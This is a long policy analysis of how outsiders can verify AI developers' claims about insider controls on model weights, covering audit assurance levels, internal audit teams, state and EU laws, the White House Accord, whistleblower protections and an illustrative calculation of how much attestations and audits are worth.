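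An AAL-1 audit would add very little to a developer's own claims about its insider controls. Testing the model as a customer doesn't show who can access the files behind it. The documents and interviews might expose a contradiction, such as a security policy that lets the head of infrastructure act alone in an emergency. If the auditor finds no contradiction, they can report only that the company makes its claims consistently.

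At AAL-2, an auditor could obtain the list of accounts that can read the stored weights, compare recorded copies with their approvals, and ask engineers how they move a model when they are in a hurry. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at this level to find basic security failures and gaps between policy and practice, but only in the areas examined. If the developer keeps weights in twelve places but lists ten, the auditor could test all ten, find nothing wrong, and miss an old backup that anyone on one team can download. She could still reasonably reach a useful conclusion, though one much narrower than the developer's claim, that copying from the ten listed systems required a second person's approval between, say, March and August.

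An AAL-3 auditor could look for the other two places herself. Because she stays for years, she might also notice an emergency permission that someone forgot to withdraw. She can read relevant internal messages and review exceptions when leaders grant them, so AAL-3 is the first level with a good chance of catching an executive who tells an administrator to skip an approval. Whoever runs the monitoring could still deceive her. If one administrator can copy the weights and then delete the record, the developer's claim is false, but the logs will show no sign of it.

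AAL-4 is meant to deal with that administrator, who would have to defeat tamper-evident logs and hardware checks that several separate teams monitor. Auditors could then support the claim even if the company were trying to deceive them, though they still couldn't rule out a method of copying that nobody had thought of. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control treaties, and no developer is close to meeting it.

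The scale deals mainly with the risk that a company deceives its auditor, but with insider controls, an employee may also deceive both. An AAL-2 auditor may correctly assume that management is honest and still reach the wrong answer, because management doesn't know about the engineer's private copy. Reviewers should therefore want a higher level of assurance for this claim than for a claim about something management does itself, such as following its own release checklist.

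Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. If the developer moved its model to a new data centre, for example, the finding about weights would lapse until somebody had checked the new storage.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Outside auditors below AAL-3 eventually leave. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers also employ a permanent audit team. Its head, the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work the team examines. Listed companies and banks commonly have such teams, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone was auditing AI developers' organisational controls in this way.

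The team could examine the models, the systems around them or the company's governance. Access controls, logging and the protection of weights belong to the systems, and controls on override belong to governance. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of systems cost less and stay current longer, because access rules change more slowly than models do and ordinary IT auditors already know how to test them. So insider controls are among the easier things for a developer to start with.

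The developer could hire all its auditors, outsource the work, or have its own chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. The last option is attractive for weight security because permanent staff could see the most sensitive details, while specialists worked in a controlled room or with access that expired after a set time. It would also limit the number of new people who could tell a thief how the storage is laid out.

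An internal auditor is still an employee, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to keep one independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder. A chief executive who dominates the board could have an auditor removed for unwelcome findings. Allowing only a committee of outside directors to dismiss the auditor or cut her budget would help. Even then, the public would usually hear about her work from the company, so a statement such as "Our internal auditors found no problems" would still be a self-attestation, like the Y-12 contractors' reports on their own inspections. An outside auditor could provide better evidence by reading the internal reports, repeating some of the tests and checking what management had fixed.

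According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. They must also describe these assignments in their safety frameworks. This could fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found when they looked for the people responsible for access policy and for pausing a model. The code lets developers choose whether their own staff or outsiders provide the assurance.

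### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 applies most directly to a developer's published claims about protecting model weights. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. When he signed the act, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the state's Attorney General could seek civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

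California's law improves on the one the SEC used against SolarWinds, because the state would not have to show that the statement mattered to investors. The law makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who had never asked whether the two-person rule worked might try to use this exception, though a court could decide that failing to ask was unreasonable.

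SB 53 doesn't require an audit. The public sees the developer's framework, but the developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. For a false claim to come to light, someone at the company would probably have to reveal it, which is why the act protects some whistleblowers. Otherwise the Attorney General might learn of it only after an incident. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but those attacks were already public.

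New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and penalties for false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter the largest developers more than the fine. The act also puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, in charge of overseeing developers. That office could matter more than the penalties if it hires people who know how to examine a company.

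### Rules about who may audit

In September 2026 California passed two laws regulating AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register, and from January 1, 2029, only auditors on it may sell covered AI audits in the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential by letting the state recognise auditors that meet a higher standard as "independent verification organizations". An executive order later that month brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

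The laws cover audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the weight-security rules in its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. But neither law requires a developer to have one, and a developer that wants an audit chooses which registered auditor to hire. There is also no fixed list of records that the developer must show every auditor.

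AB 1405 sets some useful conditions for auditors. They may not assess their own earlier work, or take on a client if a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the allegations against Delve had concerned a registered AI auditor, an investigator could have asked for those documents and seen whether anyone had run the tests.

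Registration is weak evidence of competence because it, too, relies mostly on what applicants say about their own services, certifications and procedures. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

SB 813 also gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, which can help reduce their legal liability for harm. MORSECORP's settlement gave defence contractors a reason to avoid audits. SB 813 should lead to more audits, but some developers may look for the narrowest one that still helps them in court. A judge would need to know whether the auditor had examined the control that failed.

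### Compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says the act's duties can begin while a company is still developing a model. This helps with insider risk, because an employee could steal or tamper with a model long before its release.

How much the Illinois audits reveal about insiders will depend on their scope, who picks the auditor and who can read the full report. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed the last two points. According to LegiPlex, the bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. Developers would have chosen the auditor, but they couldn't have kept a bad result from the state.

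Newsom's administration now favours compulsory oversight. His September order asked experts to consider, among other things, whether the most advanced developers should have to admit evaluators into the company, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed verification organisations would turn them into tests and keep assessing developers through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The organisations would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators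 unredacted findings.

For the state, that last provision would fix much of what went wrong with METR's November report on Anthropic, because a regulator could read the evidence even if the public couldn't. The regulator might still not act on it, as Twitter's assessments may illustrate.

The report also recommends that California consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. The state could also withdraw the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked technical skill.

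These are only recommendations, and legislators can introduce bills from December 7. A law that required auditors only to test models would leave out insider controls almost entirely, even if it gave auditors unlimited access to every model. To cover these controls, the security standards would have to name them, for example by requiring an auditor to try copying weights from an ordinary employee's account.

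### Questions from Brussels

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It first used them that month, when its AI Office asked developers for information about safety and security. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with the earlier date. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

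According to Mondaq's summary, the security questions covered protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks" and independent outside evaluation. "Human" risks presumably include insiders. The questions could improve on published policies, where developers can leave out awkward subjects, because the Commission can ask how many people can copy the weights and require documents to support the answer. The public learns little from the answers because they go to the Commission.

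The developer still supplies the answers itself, but it risks a fine if they are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Fines under the EU act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Unlike the penalties under SB 53, a fine that size would be noticeable in the accounts of even the largest developer. Penalizing incomplete answers may be especially useful, since a developer can mislead people about its insiders quite effectively by leaving things out.

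If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It is building secure test environments for these evaluations, and in extreme cases can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The developer would not choose the examiner, which is a clear advantage over the American arrangements. But examining a model won't show who can copy it. To check a developer's claim about its insider controls, the Commission would have to use its power to demand documents, and perhaps ask for the access records themselves instead of a description.

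The EU's powers may also apply to some models too late. Huxiu's commentary points out that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. An unreleased model may therefore fall outside the duties, although lawyers could dispute this. The gap may be smaller for insider controls than for safety tests, because developers often use the same storage and approval rules for released and unreleased models. Questions about a released model may therefore uncover weaknesses in the controls on both.

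### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

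Each company promises to monitor its models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and have an independent board committee receive the reports, according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company chooses the auditor. The government neither appoints an auditor nor prescribes a method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The accord doesn't list what the auditor must see, require the findings to be published or state a penalty for a false claim. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) repeats Trump's description of the approach as "self-policing".

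Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a rigorous auditor while another hired the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, and the accreditation and quality reviews she recommends would probably favour established firms like hers. But she is right about what the Accord omits, and readers can confirm this by reading one page.

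A more serious omission for insider risk is that the Accord's controls don't cover employees or the theft of weights. They all concern the behaviour and capabilities of models, and the examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems. A developer could therefore keep every promise in the Accord and have an excellent audit without the auditor checking who could copy a model.

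The board committee is the most useful part for insider controls, because auditors could report a chief executive's override to the committee instead of to the chief executive. This helps only if the directors would act on such a report. The promise is also public, so the FTC could conceivably treat a company that broke it as having deceived consumers, as it did with Twitter's assurances about security. The signatories acknowledge that turning the commitments into law may make sense as the technology develops.

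### The case against making audits compulsory

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that it would curtail innovation, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). His objection was to the whole bill, not specifically to its audits, but audits do take staff away from other work. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so requiring one before each release would delay releases considerably.

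Direct cost is a weaker objection, because legislators can limit the duty to the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its requirement to publish a framework. A million dollars would hurt a small company, and Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller developers, but a law with that limit would exempt them.

Critics are more persuasive when they point out that nobody has settled how to measure many dangerous capabilities, so a legislature might make companies pay for tests that mean little and are hard to change later. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, worry that it could become a checkbox exercise. A poor compulsory audit could do harm if regulators relaxed after a favourable report. Rice and Weber's findings about company accounts are a reason to take these concerns seriously, since auditors have had much longer to practise in that field.

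Audits also let more people see how a developer protects its weights, and METR's security lapses show that assessors make mistakes too. Developers can limit what each assessor sees, but an assessor who sees too little can't do a proper audit.

Most of these objections are stronger against compulsory tests of models than against audits of insider controls. Accountants and security specialists have spent decades checking permissions, approvals and logs. An audit need not delay a release, because the same access controls usually protect many models and an auditor can examine them at any time. There may still be too few people who understand both AI infrastructure and auditing. A legislature that doubts whether anyone can audit a model's capabilities could start with a yearly audit of who can copy or change the weights.

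## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

Even a yearly audit of who can copy a model's weights would depend on records and interviews, which can make a company's controls look better than they are in everyday practice. Employees know that practice first-hand, but whether outsiders hear about it depends largely on whom employees may tell and what they risk by speaking.

Suppose a developer publicly claims that nobody can copy the weights of an unreleased model without a colleague's approval. An engineer on its infrastructure team knows that her colleagues approve one another's requests without reading them. She also knows that a director had the rule switched off one weekend, over an administrator's objection, so that a team could meet a deadline. An auditor who compared copies with approvals would find an approval for nearly every copy, and might attribute the approvals missing from that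 weekend to a technical fault. The engineer could tell the auditor which weekend to examine and whom to ask about it.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money by speaking up. The company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

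Jacob Hilton, another former employee, described a second threat in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Under the agreements they signed on joining, staff had risked losing vested equity if OpenAI fired them for cause, which included breaching confidentiality. He wrote that employees who realised the company had broken a commitment had "no one to turn to but the company itself".

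On June 4, 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, to stop retaliating against people who raise risks publicly, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also noted that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a board committee on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were parts of the company, so the reply did not address the request for a way to report to regulators and an independent organisation.

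That July, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Such a waiver matters because the prospect of receiving a share of the money recovered can persuade people to come forward, as it may have done at MORSECORP. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy.

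### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (revised January 2026) would allow the engineer to report to her manager, the compliance, legal or HR teams, the security investigators, or an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy lists "bypassing access controls" as an example of misconduct, so one of the company's investigation teams should look into her report after checking for conflicts of interest.

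The engineer's report might receive weaker treatment if the compliance team classed it as an "AI safety concern", a category that includes breaches of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI doesn't consider its review of these concerns a formal investigation. The team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That is a sensible way to handle an honest disagreement about a product launch, but it works poorly for management override, because the director who switched off the rule may have been the right person to decide. The engineer would do better to report the incident as a bypassed access control.

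OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee of serious misconduct and escalate a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But the policy does not list the board as a place the engineer can take her report, so staff would decide whether the directors saw it.

OpenAI says it can't identify people who use the Integrity Line anonymously. But if only four people knew about an incident, the details in a report would considerably narrow the search for the person who made it. OpenAI's policy also covers contractors, but the company asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor might hesitate to report to her employer if it depended on OpenAI's business.

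OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns, including subtle forms such as isolating them, but they might not be able to enforce that promise in court. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless they do so explicitly, and that most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

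In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI welcomed it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) but, as the title suggests, considered it incomplete. At Anthropic, the whistleblowing policy would probably cover the engineer's report, because the Responsible Scaling Policy includes security against the theft of weights. It might not cover a report that Anthropic had broken a promise made outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's policy is broader, since it covers violations of any law or company policy.

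The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, and let them take reports about that officer to the board. The route to the board is a better safeguard against override than anything in OpenAI's policy, but it covers only complaints about one executive. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, though confidentiality terms could still stop an engineer from revealing details. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists channels through which outsiders can report security flaws.

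It is hard to tell from these documents whether the channels work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that four companies said they protect people who report in good faith, but those answers are also the companies' own statements. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what they do about them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer reported on the subject.

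### Going to the press

Going to a newspaper would get the engineer's story to the public fastest, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) says that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The five people who described OpenAI's security to Reuters in 2026 did so anonymously. Transformer reports that after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it.

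Reporters can't compel a company to hand over its access logs, so they would depend on what a whistleblowing engineer gave them. But they can embarrass a company into responding, and press coverage helped Kokotajlo more than any regulator did.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects an engineer who reports that her company ignored an approval rule in its published safety framework, even if nobody has stolen anything. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow their frameworks and describe their compliance truthfully, so ignoring the rule breaks the law. California already protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. According to the Institute for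 Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, staff can now safely correct a company's claims about its safety framework for the first time, though only to the authorities.

She would have a much weaker case if the framework did not mention the rule. SB 53 also protects employees who report legal but dangerous conduct, but only if they are "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer might not qualify. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve the model providing expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or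 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a thief directed himself using a stolen model wouldn't count. Developers that describe their controls vaguely therefore also leave their staff with less legal protection.

The act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that no report goes to an officer or director accused in it. The engineer's report therefore reaches the board even if compliance staff would rather withhold it. The act grants the channel only to covered employees, though the Institute thinks all employees can probably use it to report violations.

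If the engineer sued for retaliation, she would have to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. A court can also block a dismissal while the case continues. The state penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

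The act does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, so Anthropic's contract raters and METR's staff inside the company would probably have no claim under it.

A report to the state Attorney General might not lead to an investigation. He can sue over a false statement, but the Institute warns that his office needs more expertise and has no clear mandate when nobody has broken a law. Congress could also weaken California's protection for people who report lawbreaking. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a draft House bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Even if the protection survived, the engineer would struggle to use it if her employer no longer had to follow its framework.

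### Europe's reporting tool

The EU's AI Office runs an encrypted online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office is supposed to tell them what it has done.

At first, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection from retaliation. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission set August 2, 2026, as the date when the EU Whistleblower Directive would start covering reports of AI Act breaches. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for those models, so the engineer's report should now qualify for protection even if no accident has occurred, at least if the model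 is on the EU market.

The directive covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if she has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. However, most staff at the leading developers work in the United States. They could use the tool, but European law probably wouldn't protect them from being fired.

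### The federal bill

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced that May with bipartisan support, would protect the engineer better than existing laws do. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Unlike SB 53, it would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes as a failure or lapse that may lead to theft, hacking or acquisition by foreign entities. A rule that no longer stops one person from copying the weights seems to fit that description, regardless of what the company has published or whether anyone has exploited the lapse. A report that an executive could secretly alter a model fits less well, because it involves no theft.

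That report might instead qualify as one about a danger to public safety, but the bill would then protect it only if the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object that a company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They add that the bill wouldn't clearly cover external evaluators or unvested equity, and wouldn't protect people who go public. An employee who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, but that may be small compensation if she lost shares worth much more than her salary.

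The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud covered 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed about 17%, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators exposed about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed as a result of speaking up.

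Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had done so, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, though this may not hold for all whistleblowers, since award recipients are those whose reports succeeded. AIWI cites research that internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone doesn't show this, because if 90% of all reports were internal, internal reporters would make up 90% of the retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

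### What silence means

The fraud figures suggest that a lack of staff complaints would be very weak evidence that a developer's controls work. If about a third of corporate frauds come to light, as the study of Arthur Andersen's former clients suggests, and employees expose 17% of those, then employees expose only about 6% of all frauds. Outsiders would hear nothing from staff at the other 94% of companies with a fraud, so silence hardly distinguishes those companies from honest ones.

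Weak access controls may be easier to notice than fraud, because many engineers use them every day. Whether anyone reports a problem depends heavily on how many people know about it and how willing they are to speak. If 20 people know about a bypassed rule and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12%. With three witnesses and a 2% chance each, it is about 94%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the witnesses may all fear the same director, so even 20 could easily stay silent.

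A developer that restricts each project to a few people makes theft harder, but it also leaves fewer staff able to notice if a leader breaks the rules. A lack of whistleblower reports is therefore least informative about whether leaders are overriding the controls, because they may be able to choose who knows.

A single dismissal can deter other employees from raising concerns, whether or not it was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and many of her former colleagues probably can't either, but some of them may decide not to risk raising objections themselves. Employees on work visas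 could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

Others may say nothing because they don't realise anything is wrong. An engineer who approves requests without reading them may never have seen the company's published claim about approvals. SB 53 requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, but not to tell other staff what the company has promised about their work.

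A lack of whistleblower reports about model weights would be more reassuring at a company whose staff regularly report smaller problems and keep their jobs afterwards. If a company of several thousand people receives no reports about anything, its staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish some relevant figures in a yearly anonymised summary of the reports he has reviewed from covered employees.

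### Leaked secrets and mistaken reports

Companies worry that whistleblower protection would let staff release trade secrets whenever they disagreed with a decision. The concern is serious for insider controls, because an accurate account of how to bypass the approval rule would also help a thief. That is a good reason to withhold the details from newspapers, but not from a regulator. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing the reports. The engineer could also leave out most of what a thief would need, because an investigator only has to know which records to request.

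She might also be wrong, for example if the director had permission to suspend the rule or other software blocked all copying that weekend. The laws allow for honest mistakes by requiring only a reasonable belief, and OpenAI's policy does not protect people who knowingly make false reports. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel if she reports in good faith, but it protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the act if her employer identified and dismissed her.

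A mistaken report to a regulator usually takes up only some of the company's staff time if someone checks it before acting. A mistaken newspaper story can do more damage, and a correction rarely undoes all of it. Companies that fear such stories have good reason to make their internal channels work, because an employee who gets a prompt and convincing explanation may have nothing left to tell a reporter.

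## How much weight an unchecked claim deserves, and what would make it checkable

Employees, auditors, reporters and intruders have all exposed gaps between an organisation's claims about its controls and its actual practice, but each of them also missed something.

| Organisation | Claim | What exposed the gap | How long that took | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It aimed to give staff only the access their work required | Employees who talked to reporters | 29 months from its 2024 post | Whether anyone could copy the weights alone |
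| Twitter | Its security programme met the FTC's order | Its former head of security | Nearly three years from the end of the period PwC assessed | The true number of people with access |
| SolarWinds | It set access by need | A break-in, then a government lawsuit | About two years from an engineer's internal warning | Whether a court would have found the claim false |
| MORSECORP | It scored 104 out of 110 | An outside consultant | 18 months, plus 11 before the company corrected the score | How many other contractors had inflated scores |
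| US listed companies | Their accounting controls worked | The first compulsory tests by auditors | About three months from the last certification | Many weaknesses that surfaced only when companies corrected their accounts |
| Y-12 | Its security was good | Three trespassers | About two years of favourable ratings | How well the site controlled its own staff |
| Anthropic | Its security covered unsophisticated insiders | Somebody outside the company | Several weeks of unauthorised use | Any misuse that no outsider happened to notice |

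These times are rough and probably too short, because nobody knows when most of the claims first became untrue. In most of these cases, somebody inside knew about the problem before it came out. OpenAI's staff had complained for years, MORSECORP had its consultant's result, and officials at Y-12 received a daily list of broken equipment. The easiest evidence for a reviewer to get is therefore often a record the organisation already has, such as its list of exceptions, overdue repairs or unresolved complaints. Anthropic is an exception, because it apparently hadn't noticed its contractors' access until the outsider reported it.

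The cases can't show how often such claims are false, since most of them became known only because something went wrong. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) retells a wartime example of this problem. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Those that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, so the fuselage seemed to need it more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with badly damaged engines hadn't returned, and recommended armouring the engines.

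A reviewer of AI developers similarly lacks data on the companies whose claims were true and those whose false claims nobody has discovered. To find out how common false claims are, assessors would have to check developers whether or not anyone had complained. There are few enough leading developers that assessors could check them all.

### An illustrative calculation

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe real developers.

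Suppose 100 of 200 developers have working insider controls. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a developer should be 50% confident in its controls. If 98 of the 100 developers with working controls attest to having them, and so do 80 of the 100 without, the likelihood ratio is 98% divided by 80%, or 1.225. Of the 178 developers that attest, 98 have working controls, so an attestation raises the reviewer's confidence only to about 55%.

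Now suppose that independent auditors examine all 178 developers. They pass 95% of those with working controls and 25% of those without, which comes to about 93 developers with working controls and 20 without. The reviewer can now be about 82% confident that a developer that passed has working controls. The ratio of the audit's two pass rates is 95% divided by 25%, or 3.8. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method of comparing the audit with the attestation by taking the logarithm of each one's ratio, as Good and Turing did in wartime codebreaking. On that measure, the audit carries more than six times as much weight as the attestation.

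A refusal to attest would be more informative than an attestation. Only two of the 22 developers that refuse have working controls, so a refusal lowers the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 9%. Real refusals would be weaker evidence, because a company may refuse on its lawyers' advice or to avoid helping a thief. Still, asking for a precise statement is worthwhile even when a yes would prove little.

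A safety case usually needs several claims about the company to be true at once. If it needs three independent claims, and a successful audit leaves each one 82% likely, the chance that all three hold is 0.82³, or about 55%. That is only as confident as the reviewer was in a single claim after one unchecked attestation. Claims about one company are seldom independent, because the same hurried managers may be responsible for all of them. Depending on how the claims are related, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 46% to 82%.

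The result also depends on the reviewer's starting estimate and on how often auditors pass failing controls. If she started by assuming that only 20% of developers had working controls, the attestation and the audit together would leave her about 54% confident. If she started at 50% but auditors passed 68% of failing controls, as Rice and Weber's study of company accounts suggests they might, she would end up about 63% confident.

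### Audits that repeat the company's account

The 82% figure holds only if auditors would fail most developers with bad controls, including those that sincerely attested to good ones. An auditor who mainly reads the company's policies and interviews its managers will often repeat their mistakes. If such auditors passed 80% of the attesting developers with bad controls, instead of 25%, a pass would raise the reviewer's confidence from 55% to only about 59%.

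Bloomfield and Rushby's general rule is to seek further evidence that the reviewer would expect if the claim were true, but would find surprising given only the evidence she already has. If a manager says that nobody acting alone can copy the weights, a policy document with the same rule would not be surprising. It would be more surprising, and more informative, if a skilled tester with an engineer's account spent a month trying to copy a decoy file and failed.

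They also distinguish between claims about "something measured" and claims about "something useful", and recommend judging the evidence by how well it supports the useful claim. By that standard, a sample of properly approved access requests is almost no evidence that few people can access the weights.

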